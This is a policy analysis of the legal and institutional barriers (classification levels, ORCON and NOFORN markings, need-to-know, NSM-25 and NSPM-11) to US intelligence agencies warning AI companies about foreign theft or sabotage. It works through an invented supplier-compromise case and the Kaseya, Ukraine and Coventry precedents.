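# Classified Intelligence on State Threats and the Barriers to Sharing It with AI Companies

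## What has to happen before a secret warning reaches an AI company?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign states have reasons to steal from them, recruit insiders and perhaps sabotage them, and an intelligence agency may learn of such an operation before the company does. Much of what the agency knows is classified, and government rules bar most of the engineers who could stop the operation from reading it. Many of the leading labs are American, so the US rules matter most.

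### What states want from a lab, and who might notice

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI lab is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how the US government would cope with sudden AI threats, explains, drawing on earlier work on lab security, that the weights are the end product of all the computing power, prepared data and better algorithms that went into training, and that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Research methods are also worth stealing, at least for a state with enough computing power to train its own models. A state that can only send a model questions may still gain from distillation, which here means training another model on its outputs without the owner's permission.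 Staff can be targets too, both for what they know and for the access they can give.

The US government is considering most of the steps on this list. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in the national security enterprise, tasks the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA) with helping willing companies secure frontier technology, including against distillation. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, says in its overview *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that this work could include vetting personnel, hardening data centers and running joint exercises in which friendly attackers test the defences.

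Any of several agencies might discover the plan. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, might pick up the planners' messages. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) might hear of it from a human source. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions, might come across a lab's name while working on another victim's case. An allied service might learn of the plan first and pass it to Washington on its own conditions. NSPM-11 also puts the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US agencies as a group, in charge of priorities for intelligence on foreign AI. Horizon describes that task as covering the models other countries build and how they apply and govern them, which is not quite the same as looking for operations against American labs.

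In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described a scenario in which a US lab has built a model so capable that it wants to pause and develop better safeguards. Intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning a cyberattack to steal its weights. The lab has invested heavily in security, but not enough to keep out a state, and its contact with the agencies consists of little more than workshops, roundtables and voluntary standards. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. Because stolen weights can't be recalled, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention. They want intelligence that shows intent before an attack, and they suggest closer partnerships with labs to strengthen security quickly. However, the scenario leaves out how the lab would learn of the signs and act on them. Several of the paper's ten main recommendations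 (interviews with lab employees, hotlines, resident auditors) would move information from labs to the government, but none provides a way to pass a classified warning to the company under attack.

### Levels, markings and conditions for access

The US classification system rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives was still applying in a notice of 17 August (ISOO, 2026). Section 1.2 defines three levels by the harm that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt. The information must also belong to a category listed in section 1.4.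 These categories include intelligence sources and methods, meaning the people, access and techniques through which an agency obtains intelligence, and most warnings about a foreign operation would qualify on that ground.

The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. If a lab's own engineers find that someone has broken into a supplier's server, no classification rule stops them from telling the whole industry. But the same fact may be Top Secret if the NSA learns it by eavesdropping on the intruders, because repeating it could reveal the eavesdropping.

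Agencies often restrict intelligence beyond its classification level by designating it sensitive compartmented information (SCI). They hold SCI in restricted channels, and a person needs explicit admission to each one. Information at any of the three levels can be SCI, although people sometimes describe SCI as a level above Top Secret. The channel for intercepted communications is Special Intelligence, marked SI on documents. Staff may store, read and discuss SCI only in an accredited room or building, known as a SCIF.

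Some markings control onward sharing separately from the classification level. ORCON ("originator controlled") leaves the decision to the originator, the agency that produced the intelligence. Under ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, anyone who wants to pass ORCON material beyond those already entitled to it needs the originator's permission in advance. Recipients also need permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action on it, and for a warning this second rule may matter more than the first. NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars release in any form to foreign governments, organizations and other foreign entities unless the originator consents, according to ODNI's companion guidance on foreign disclosure, also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*. Even green card holders, who can live and work in the United States, cannot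 have access, according to the Defense Department's guidance page *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*.

ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) requires anyone who writes a new document from marked intelligence to carry over the control markings, unless the originator agrees otherwise. The directive also instructs officials to use the least restrictive controls that are appropriate.

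Section 4.1(a) of the executive order sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency head or a delegate must have found the person eligible, which in practice means the person has a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

Section 6.1(dd) defines need-to-know as a determination by someone in the executive branch that the recipient requires the information to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function". The engineer who runs the threatened machines may need the warning more than anyone in the ordinary sense, but protecting the lab's own property is not obviously a governmental function. An official could reasonably answer that securing frontier AI has become a government task, now that NSPM-11 assigns part of it to the NSA, and that the engineer assists in it. The engineer can't make that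 determination herself.

It is also unclear whether an AI company counts as a "U.S. entity." When a report has no ORCON marking, section 4.1(i)(1) lets an agency that holds it pass it to another agency or to a U.S. entity without asking the originator, provided the readers meet the three conditions. The definition of "U.S. entity" includes private firms that serve as part of the nation's critical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention AI companies. A lab might qualify through its data centers or as an information technology firm.

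### An invented case

The following case is fictional. A small software vendor sells a tool that monitors the load and temperature of servers. A lab runs the tool on every machine in its training cluster, the linked computers on which it trains its models. The tool automatically fetches updates from the vendor's update server, so whoever controls that server can put any software they choose on the lab's machines.

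The NSA intercepts an exchange in which one foreign intelligence officer tells another that their service controls the update server and will use it against the lab within ten days. The resulting report is marked TOP SECRET//SI//ORCON/NOFORN.

The exchange is useful to the lab in some respects and silent in others.

| What the lab's engineers need | What the intercept contains |
|---|---|
| Which supplier to distrust | The vendor's name, and the claim that the service controls its update server |
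| How long they have | Ten days at most, counting from the conversation |
| What to search for in network records | One domain name, which the tampered update will contact |
| How to recognize the tampered update | Nothing; the officers do not describe the file |
| Whether earlier updates were already bad | Nothing; the officers do not mention when they took the server |
| Whether the aim is to copy weights or to ruin training | Nothing; the officers mention only the cluster |

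The intercept also contains details that the engineers don't need and the NSA badly wants to protect: the names of the two officers, the channel they used, the date and hour, and a remark that only a few colleagues know of the plan.

So even a lab that could read every word would still have to investigate, but the first three rows are enough to act on. The engineers could switch off automatic updates from one vendor, cut the tool's connection to the internet, and search their records for the domain. (A domain name used this way is an indicator, a technical sign of an attack that a machine can look for.) None of that requires the officers' names, so on paper the useful details can be separated from the secret ones. But because of the remark about the handful of colleagues, if the lab suddenly drops this vendor in this particular week, the foreign service has a short list of people and channels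 to examine.

### From the intercept to the engineer

An analyst first has to recognize what the conversation means. That is easy here because the officers name the lab. If they had named only the vendor, an analyst who follows that foreign service might have reported a break-in at an obscure software firm, with no way of knowing whose clusters run its product. The warning would have stopped there because the lab had that information and the government did not. Recognition can also fail higher up. Wasil and colleagues describe officials who receive alarming information about AI and don't know whom to tell, and senior officials who dismiss it because they lack the background to see why it matters.

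Once the analyst has written the report, its markings determine who can read it. Readers need a clearance, access to the SI channel and a need to know, and the same conditions apply to anyone at the lab. An FBI agent who reads the report and simply telephones the lab to pass on its contents risks the sanctions in section 5.5 of the executive order, which range from a reprimand to suspension without pay, removal and loss of access. These sanctions apply to negligent as well as deliberate disclosure.

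The remaining step is the originator's decision, which stays inside one agency if the NSA's own AI Security Center delivers the warning. If the FBI delivers it, the FBI must first ask the NSA. Under the ORCON guidance, the originator reviews a request within three days. If it needs longer, it must justify the extension and should generally decide within seven days. If the report took two days to write and circulate and the NSA then used all seven, its decision would come on day nine of ten. Requests that require immediate action can be answered within 24 hours under a faster track. ODNI's examples are arrests, military operations and diplomatic intervention. Blocking a software update is not on the list, but the list does not exclude it. The FBI would have to justify the urgency, and would do well to request the faster track on the first day.

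If the NSA refuses, it must give the FBI a written justification, and the FBI can ultimately appeal to the DNI. The ten-day period keeps running throughout. A refusal would rest on an intelligence gain-loss judgment, in which the agency weighs the benefit of sharing against the collection it might lose.

US agencies have a duty to warn of physical threats, but no general duty to warn that would favor telling the lab. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) describes the directive that formalized the duty. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim, with some exceptions. The target can be a place of business. The duty would therefore apply to a plan to bomb the lab's offices, but not to a plan to copy the valuable information inside them.

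If the NSA agrees, someone must decide in what form to release the warning. Officials can lower the classification, but the FBI cannot, on its own authority, lower that of an NSA report. Section 3.1(b) gives that power only to the original classifier, that person's successor or supervisor, and officials with written delegation. More often the originator would write a tearline, a version that gives the substance without the sources and methods. Government policy has long favoured this. In 2013 the White House's *EO 13636* required agencies to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats that identify a specific targeted entity, and to set up a process for getting them to that entity rapidly. The vendor case fits that description almost exactly. But the order also required agencies to protect sources and methods, which left the originator with the hard question of what the report could contain.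 The unclassified version might name the vendor, or it might just as easily advise the lab to review the security of its suppliers, which a lab with hundreds of suppliers could not do in a week.

Releasing the original report instead means finding a reader at the lab who is eligible, has signed the agreement, has been admitted to the SI channel and has a need to know. Section 4.2(b) of the order makes an exception for emergencies. To respond to an imminent threat to life, or in defense of the homeland, an agency head or designee may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, even if it carries an ORCON-type restriction. The official must keep the disclosure and the number of recipients small and promptly tell the originator, and the information stays classified. Nobody's life is at risk in the vendor case, so the exception would apply only if stopping the theft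 or sabotage of an AI model counts as defending the homeland, a phrase the order doesn't define. An official who wanted to help could read it broadly, but the lack of a definition also makes it easy to justify refusing.

Delivery can also fail. An unclassified warning can go by telephone, if the caller has the number of someone at the lab who will take it seriously. A Top Secret SCI report has to be read in a secure facility (SCIF) by someone who can get there in time. Agencies also need staff to make the calls. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that coordinates security guidance for critical infrastructure, would be a natural choice to deliver warnings, but Horizon reported in mid-2026 that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

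Suppose all of this goes well, and on day six the lab's head of security, who happens to hold the right clearance, reads the full report in a government SCIF. She now knows which server to block, but the engineer who runs the cluster has no clearance. The ORCON guidance requires her to get the originator's approval before passing the information on, and she also needs advance permission to block the server, because that is an operational action. A well-drafted request would have covered both from the start, since ODNI requires the requesting agency to list every proposed use and recipient. If the FBI asked only to brief the head of security, she has to go back to the NSA for permission to use what she has read, and the cluster keeps installing the vendor's updates while she waits.

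## Do AI companies receive classified warnings today?

Neither the US government nor any frontier AI company appears to have publicly confirmed a classified warning about a particular foreign operation against a lab. Such warnings may still exist, since a company that received one could not announce it. The public record consists of official commitments made since October 2024, some much firmer than others, and a few news reports on how closely labs and intelligence agencies now work together.

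### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also called NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Section 3.2 starts from the judgment that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI advances, through research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. It gave the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days to review intelligence collection priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI. It gave ODNI 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to take all appropriate steps to reduce those risks.

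Both tasks could help an agency notice a threat. In the hypothetical case of the monitoring tool, a good list of the labs' suppliers might have helped an analyst who heard only the vendor's name, though a list of critical points in the supply chain would probably cover chip factories before small software firms. But neither task involves passing information to a company. The closest provisions in the public text are a policy of providing "appropriate Government assistance" to non-government entities "as necessary" and an instruction to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known AI cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats. Such guidance helps a lab strengthen its defences in general, but a lab would not learn from it that a foreign service had taken over one of its suppliers.

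Yet the White House fact sheet released the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), says the memorandum directs agencies to give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information necessary to keep their inventions secure". The memorandum's public text contains no such order. The order may be in the classified annex, which the public text describes only as addressing additional sensitive issues, including adversaries' use of AI. Or the fact sheet may overstate the memorandum's general policy of assistance. An order in the annex would have bound the agencies, but the developers it was meant to protect could not have read it.

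Official descriptions of the memorandum similarly go further than its public text on intelligence priorities. According to the fact sheet, the memorandum made collection on operations against the AI sector a top-tier priority. ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector* reports that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described it in the same terms. The public text orders only a review and recommendations. The review was due on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office, and the supply-chain list was due three months later. Neither the results of the review nor the list appears to be public.

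### Promises about distillation, and a bill

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed the problem for companies that use AI. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create an information sharing and analysis center for AI, a hub through which organizations exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would spread AI-security threat information and intelligence across US critical infrastructure. An AI lab may or may not count as critical infrastructure, and a hub with many members suits only information that an agency is willing to let all of them see. The intercept about the update server would be especially unsuitable for sharing there.

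A more specific promise followed on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described it as a plan to share intelligence with American AI companies. The memorandum, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, commits the administration to sharing information about foreign attempts at industrial-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". Defenders want those details, and the public text of NSM-25 contains nothing as concrete.

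But the promise covers only distillation, which is probably the threat that labs are best placed to detect for themselves. Anyone who distills a model through the lab's own service has to query it, and the lab keeps records of those queries. By the time of the memorandum, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic had already named three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI) and counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An agency could add information missing from those records, such as who ordered a campaign, and an advisory on distillation came out in September 2026. By contrast, a lab may have no records of a plan to copy its weights through a compromised supplier until the theft has begun.

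Congress has considered putting some of this into law. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the executive branch to determine which foreign entities have extracted capabilities from American models, and how. Section 4(f) would create a voluntary, confidential mechanism for model owners to share information with the government, as *Just Security* describes it. *Just Security* presumes that information would flow both ways in practice, which may be right, but that would depend on the agencies' habits and not on the statute. Another provision may be more useful here. It would require the executive branch to evaluate the help it gives model owners and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years, so members could at least ask how many warnings had gone out. After the committee vote, the bill still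 needed to pass both chambers, possibly as part of the annual defense authorization bill.

According to the same *Just Security* article, AI labs have held back from telling each other about distillation attacks because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some antitrust protection when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The article recommends that Congress add explicit protection for sharing information about AI security risks. An agency that warns one lab therefore can't assume the warning will reach the others, even if it is unclassified.

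### What NSPM-11 requires

Two presidential documents followed in June 2026. The first, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, is mostly about the risk that AI models pose to other people's computers. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA helps run a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how the NSA rated its model, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The order also creates a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates the distribution of patches. This would do little for the lab in the invented case, because the monitoring tool need not contain any flaw, and a patch for it would arrive from the server that the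 foreign service controls.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) came three days later and dealt with the labs' own security. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Section 4(c) gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the DNI and the NSA director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The same section gave the AI Security Center its task of helping those companies.

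The agencies must develop the partnerships but have wide discretion over what they include. Partnerships "may include" the vetting help, data-center protection and joint exercises that Horizon listed, along with threat intelligence, security research that companies cannot do alone, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. An agency could hold one exercise with one lab, share no reports, and still plausibly claim to have met the section's requirements.

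An agency that chose to share threat intelligence could still withhold all its classified reports, because the memorandum does not define "threat intelligence" and security firms routinely sell unclassified products under that name. A monthly bulletin on the habits of known hacking groups would qualify. So would a full briefing on the intercept, but only if it met all the conditions that applied before June 2026. Section 4(c) does not grant anyone a security clearance or accredit any room for classified material. It also does not mention ORCON, so the FBI would still need the NSA's permission to pass on the intercept. Section 7(b) makes the whole memorandum subject to applicable law and available funds. Section 7(c) rules out any right enforceable in court, so a lab could not use the memorandum to sue an agency that knew of a plot and did not warn it.

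Help with vetting might let a lab benefit from classified intelligence, although it would not make anyone there eligible to read it. A lab might ask an agency about a candidate for a sensitive job, and the agency might answer only that it advised against the hire. NSPM-11 leaves open whether agencies will offer this, and what they would do about a candidate whose name appears only in a report they cannot use.

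The loose wording can be defended because a strict order to share would have conflicted with the originating agency's control over its reports, and agencies might have complied by sending out many uninformative ones. A partnership that begins with exercises and technical support could build the trust that later warnings depend on. However, a lab planning its security for the next year can't count on receiving those warnings.

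The memorandum's other uses of "partnership" also suggest that warnings were not the main concern. GovExec (2026) reported that NSPM-11 calls for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. That phrase comes from section 2(a), whose stated aim is to get frontier models to national security staff without delay. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, offers "new partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to secure AI against global threats. Unlike its 2024 predecessor, it does not mention timely counterintelligence information.

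The instructions on intelligence collection also changed. NSM-25 had called for better identification of foreign intelligence threats to the American AI sector. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11, which sets the DNI's task on foreign AI, provides for sharing findings with allies but does not mention American labs as targets or recipients. The practical effect is hard to judge because the government's detailed collection priorities are in a separate framework. If threats to the labs were ever ranked higher there, that ranking could have survived the repeal. NSPM-11 also required a classified annex of its own by 3 September 2026. The annex might contain a firmer order to warn companies, but, as in 2024, the companies would have no way to check.

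### A lab that has fallen out with the government

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires certain agency heads, including the Secretary of War and the DNI, to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that has repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. One of these policies is that no company should be able to disable or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the rule is aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and observers largely saw it as a response to a legal battle the Pentagon was already fighting.

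That battle is with Anthropic, which declined to relax some of its restrictions on military uses of its models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

An agency head may grant exceptions to section 3(b) for up to a year where the relationship is necessary for national security, and the memorandum lists "threat intelligence sharing" as one of the grounds. This does not guarantee that companies will keep receiving warnings, because agency heads do not have to grant exceptions. They must personally report any exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, which might discourage officials who do not want to be seen helping a company the White House is angry with. The listed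 ground also does not specify who must share intelligence with whom, so an agency could use an exception to keep getting information from labs, such as records of foreign hackers misusing their models, without sending any back.

On a plain reading, a lab doesn't need the exception to receive a warning. Section 3(b) ends contracts, but an agency can still contact a company it buys nothing from. Section 4(c) is open to any willing company, including one that is suing the Pentagon. However, if a lab's only cleared employees hold their clearances because of a classified contract, ending that contract could leave the lab with nobody allowed to read a classified warning.

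Anthropic's case is mildly reassuring on this point. The NSA obtained exceptions and was using versions of the company's Mythos model experimentally by August 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited by *Defense One*. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to one version in a separate dispute over export controls. So the relationship survived, but the known exceptions served the agency's need for the model. It is not public whether anyone made similar arrangements to keep Anthropic informed of threats.

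### What agencies have done since

The documented facts are mostly about access to models. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's contact point for AI developers, announced agreements with developers. NIST (2026) says these agreements allow testing in classified environments and support sharing information about what the models can do and how to improve them. The same month, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Companies that do such work probably employ some people with clearances, whom an agency could brief. But those people may well be the ones who install software for the military and have no authority over the clusters where the next model is training.

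On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that there were "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially the frontier companies. Kosiba named none of them and spoke mainly about the agency's wish for access to every model. The section 4(c) deadline passed on 3 October, and no agency appears to have named a partner under that section. A day later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's engagement with AI firms, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was absent from the project. The new body might become the route for warnings, but the timing alone doesn't show that it is connected to section 4(c).

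The best evidence of a working confidential channel is a news report in which the labs warned the government, rather than the other way around. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The talks began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. In early December the NSA issued a public warning about encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

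VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal this work. That general worry is reasonable, but it is not evidence that an agency had detected a plot, and VandeHei does not say whether officials gave the labs any intelligence to support it. Still, if months of talks between three companies and two government bodies could stay out of the news, the lack of any public trace of a classified warning is weak evidence that none has been given. The request to pause also suggests how an agency could act on a secret without revealing it. In the invented case, the NSA could ask the lab to switch off all outside software updates for two weeks without explaining why. A lab that trusted the agency might agree, but the request would still count as a use of the intercept, and the foreign service might notice the sudden halt just as easily as if the lab had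 known the reason for it.

AI labs have been hiring people who used to work at intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation, which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff for risks. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. These people know whom to call in government, and they give officials with information to pass on a known contact at each company. Any who still hold clearances would be easier to brief, but briefing them would still require a need-to-know finding and the originator's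 consent.

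## Why would an agency hold back a warning from the company under attack?

An agency that refuses to release a report has usually judged that the intelligence it might lose is worth more than the warning. This judgment is called intelligence gain-loss, a term also used in US military doctrine. *JP 3-12* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on cyberspace operations, requires a gain-loss assessment, as far as practicable, before forces act in networks outside the military's own, because such actions could compromise sources and methods. Commanders then weigh the operation's risks against other ways of reaching the same objective.

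The manual also says that, if circumstances allow, weighing gains against losses may favour watching an intruder in the military's own networks while limiting its movements. An agency that watches a foreign service move against an AI lab is in a more comfortable position than the military, since the network at risk is not its own.

### How a blocked server gives away a source

A warning only helps if the lab acts on it, and the attacker may see what the lab does. In the invented case, the foreign service can see which customers fetch updates from the vendor's server. If the lab's machines stop fetching them on day six, the service will probably notice and look for an explanation, such as a change of supplier or the lab's engineers spotting strange traffic on their own. The more explanations like these there are, the less the service can infer from the change.

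The attacking service will also ask who knew about the plan. If 300 people did, the leak could have come from any of them or their devices, and the service might never find it. If only five did, the service can quickly replace their phones and question them all. It can also test them by giving each a different date or vendor and seeing which one the lab reacts to. The agency is therefore most likely to lose the sources closest to a small group of planners, which are often its best.

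Firing an employee is more likely to expose the source of a warning than blocking a malicious server, which any competent security team might have found on its own. If a foreign service has recruited an engineer at a lab, perhaps only her handler and a few of the handler's superiors know. If the lab fires her for no visible reason, it alerts them that someone is reading their messages. The lab could wait until an audit turns up a believable reason, but she would keep her access in the meantime.

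Public disclosure carries the same risk on a larger scale. In *Out of the Shadows*, an Army War College monograph on US intelligence sharing over Ukraine, Jones (2026) explains that each declassified report identifies a person or organization the United States is collecting intelligence on. The adversary can then tighten security around that target.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the theft would cost the lab $500 million and the source is worth $1 billion, counting everything it would report in future. A full warning has a 40% chance of stopping the theft and a 25% chance of losing the source. A sanitized warning, which leaves out details that could reveal the source, has a 20% chance of stopping the theft and a 5% chance of losing the source.

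| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full warning | 40% of $500 million = $200 million | 25% of $1 billion = $250 million | −$50 million |
| Sanitized warning | 20% of $500 million = $100 million | 5% of $1 billion = $50 million | +$50 million |
| Silence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On these numbers, sending the full warning would be worse than sending no warning. The agency should send the sanitized version, even though the lab would then be half as likely to stop the theft as it would be with the full warning.

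The result is sensitive to the two dollar values. Moving from the sanitized warning to the full one adds 20 percentage points to the chance of stopping the theft and 20 to the chance of losing the source. With these probabilities, the full warning is the better choice whenever the theft would cost more than the source is worth. If the source is worth more than four times the cost of the theft, silence is the best choice. That threshold is $2 billion here, so an agency that valued its source at slightly more than double the true figure would stay silent without realizing its mistake.

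The agency normally sets both values. It knows the source better than anyone else, but it may have little idea what a set of model weights cost to produce or what a foreign state could do with them. It can't easily ask the lab, because asking would itself be a hint. The $500 million also covers only the lab's own loss. If the foreign state could use the model to attack other people's networks, the harm to the country might well exceed $1 billion, and the full warning would then be the right choice.

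A single net figure also hides who bears each loss. The lab's owners bear the cost of the theft, while the agency and the public it serves bear the loss of the source. A full warning is worth $200 million to the lab and costs it nothing, but an agency that counted only its own losses would see a $250 million loss and no benefit.

Agencies' incentives favor protecting a source over warning a company, even if few agencies would make the choice that crudely. When an agency loses a source, the people who spent years developing it have to explain the loss and find a replacement. Outsiders will probably blame a theft of model weights on the lab's security, and the report that might have prevented the theft stays classified. Fear of a later inquiry gives officials a reason to share the warning, but only if they expect the inquiry to find the report.

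### Kaseya, Ukraine and Coventry

In July 2021 REvil, a Russia-based criminal gang, used software from Kaseya, a Florida company, to infect businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. Kaseya counted 54 directly infected clients and estimated that the attack reached 800 to 1,500 businesses in all. According to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*, the FBI had the key, having gained access to REvil's servers after the gang attacked the meat processor JBS in June, but did not give it to Kaseya until 21 July.

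Schneier (2021), in *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, quotes the Washington Post's explanation of the delay. The FBI was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to tip the gang off, other agencies agreed to wait, and a government assessment found the harm less severe than officials had first feared. But REvil's platform went offline before the FBI could act. The House Oversight Committee (2021) sent the FBI a letter on 29 September asking it to explain the delay, signed by the committee's Democratic chairwoman and its senior Republican.

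The key came too late to help some victims much. Joshua Justice, whose Maryland IT company had about 120 affected customers, told the Post that his company had already begun restoring all its clients' systems, MSSP Alert reported. Kaseya did not know how many of its 54 clients had managed to use the key.

The decision to wait may still have been right even though the operation failed, because breaking up REvil might have spared future victims more than current victims lost by the delay. However, that benefit depended on the gang staying where it was, while victims' losses grew every day. The agencies that agreed to wait paid none of the recovery bills, and the government itself judged how bad the harm was. Kaseya also differs from the vendor case in a way that makes delay look worse for AI labs, because a late warning cannot recover stolen weights, whereas a decryption key that arrives late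 still unlocks some files.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the US government instead published much of what it knew. Jones describes how the White House deliberately leaked a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs to the Washington Post. On 3 December 2021, the Post reported that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 14 January 2022, officials revealed that Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack it could blame on Ukrainians. On 3 February, they exposed a plan to film a fake atrocity as a pretext for war.

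President Biden decided to declassify, though the intelligence agencies remained hesitant. Officials proposed items for release, and intelligence experts told them which ones could go out, always without the sources and methods. Commercial satellite pictures let outsiders check some of the claims. They probably also helped conceal secret sources, since anyone could buy an image of a tank park, but they couldn't do this for claims such as the plan for a fake video, which no satellite could have photographed.

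Jones judges that the disclosures helped unify NATO and probably disrupted and delayed Russian plans, but they did not stop the invasion. It is not publicly known whether the agencies lost any sources as a result. William Burns, then director of the CIA, expected the practice to continue if it remained "the exception, not the rule". James Clapper, a former DNI, applauded the strategy in The Cipher Brief's *The US is Engaging in a Strategy to Share Intelligence on Russia*, but warned that the returns diminish after the first one or two disclosures and that the risk to sources remains.

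The Ukraine case shows that agencies will take large risks with their sources when a president decides the stakes justify it, but a lab can't count on that kind of attention. The US government also wanted Russia to know it was being watched, whereas in the vendor case, alerting the foreign service is the main drawback of a warning. If the service learns that its plan has leaked, it may give up on the lab, but it may also try again through a supplier that no agency is watching.

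The most famous story of a government letting an attack happen to protect a source is false. In the story, Winston Churchill knew from decoded German messages that bombers would strike Coventry on 14 November 1940, but left the city undefended so that Germany would not suspect that Britain had broken its Enigma code. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to three books from the 1970s that contradict one another. F. W. Winterbotham wrote that Coventry's name came through on the afternoon of the raid, Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two days' notice, and William Stevenson wrote that the spymaster William Stephenson advised Churchill to let the city burn.

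Gilbert (2008), Churchill's biographer, used the wartime archives to show what Churchill had actually read. By 12 November, decoded messages had revealed that a major raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming, but not where. Air Intelligence gave Churchill five possible targets, all in or around London or in the southeast. On the afternoon of the raid, he turned his car back to London because he expected the bombs to fall there. He spent much of the evening waiting for them on the Air Ministry roof, but the raid hit Coventry, where it killed 507 civilians.

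The government did not hold back its defences either. An Air Staff note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"* records that commanders ordered countermeasures at 3 a.m. on 14 November, before anyone had identified the target. When German radio beams pointed to Coventry, Gilbert writes, the Air Ministry sent bombers against the airfields in France, kept fighters over the city and called in fire engines from the surrounding towns. Bletchley Park's *The Coventry Myth* (2015), a podcast from the museum at the wartime codebreaking centre, also rejects the story.

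A captured German airman had named Coventry and Birmingham as targets, and McIver describes a separate decoded message of 12 November that pointed to a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. Analysts doubted the airman and did not connect the message with Moonlight Sonata. They failed to recognize the warning, as can happen when an analyst hears only a vendor's name. Protecting the source was still a real concern. John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, later wrote that everyone who handled the decoded messages knew they must not arouse German suspicions for a short-term advantage, but he added that "no dilemma arose" over Coventry.

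### Why the duty to warn stops at threats to life

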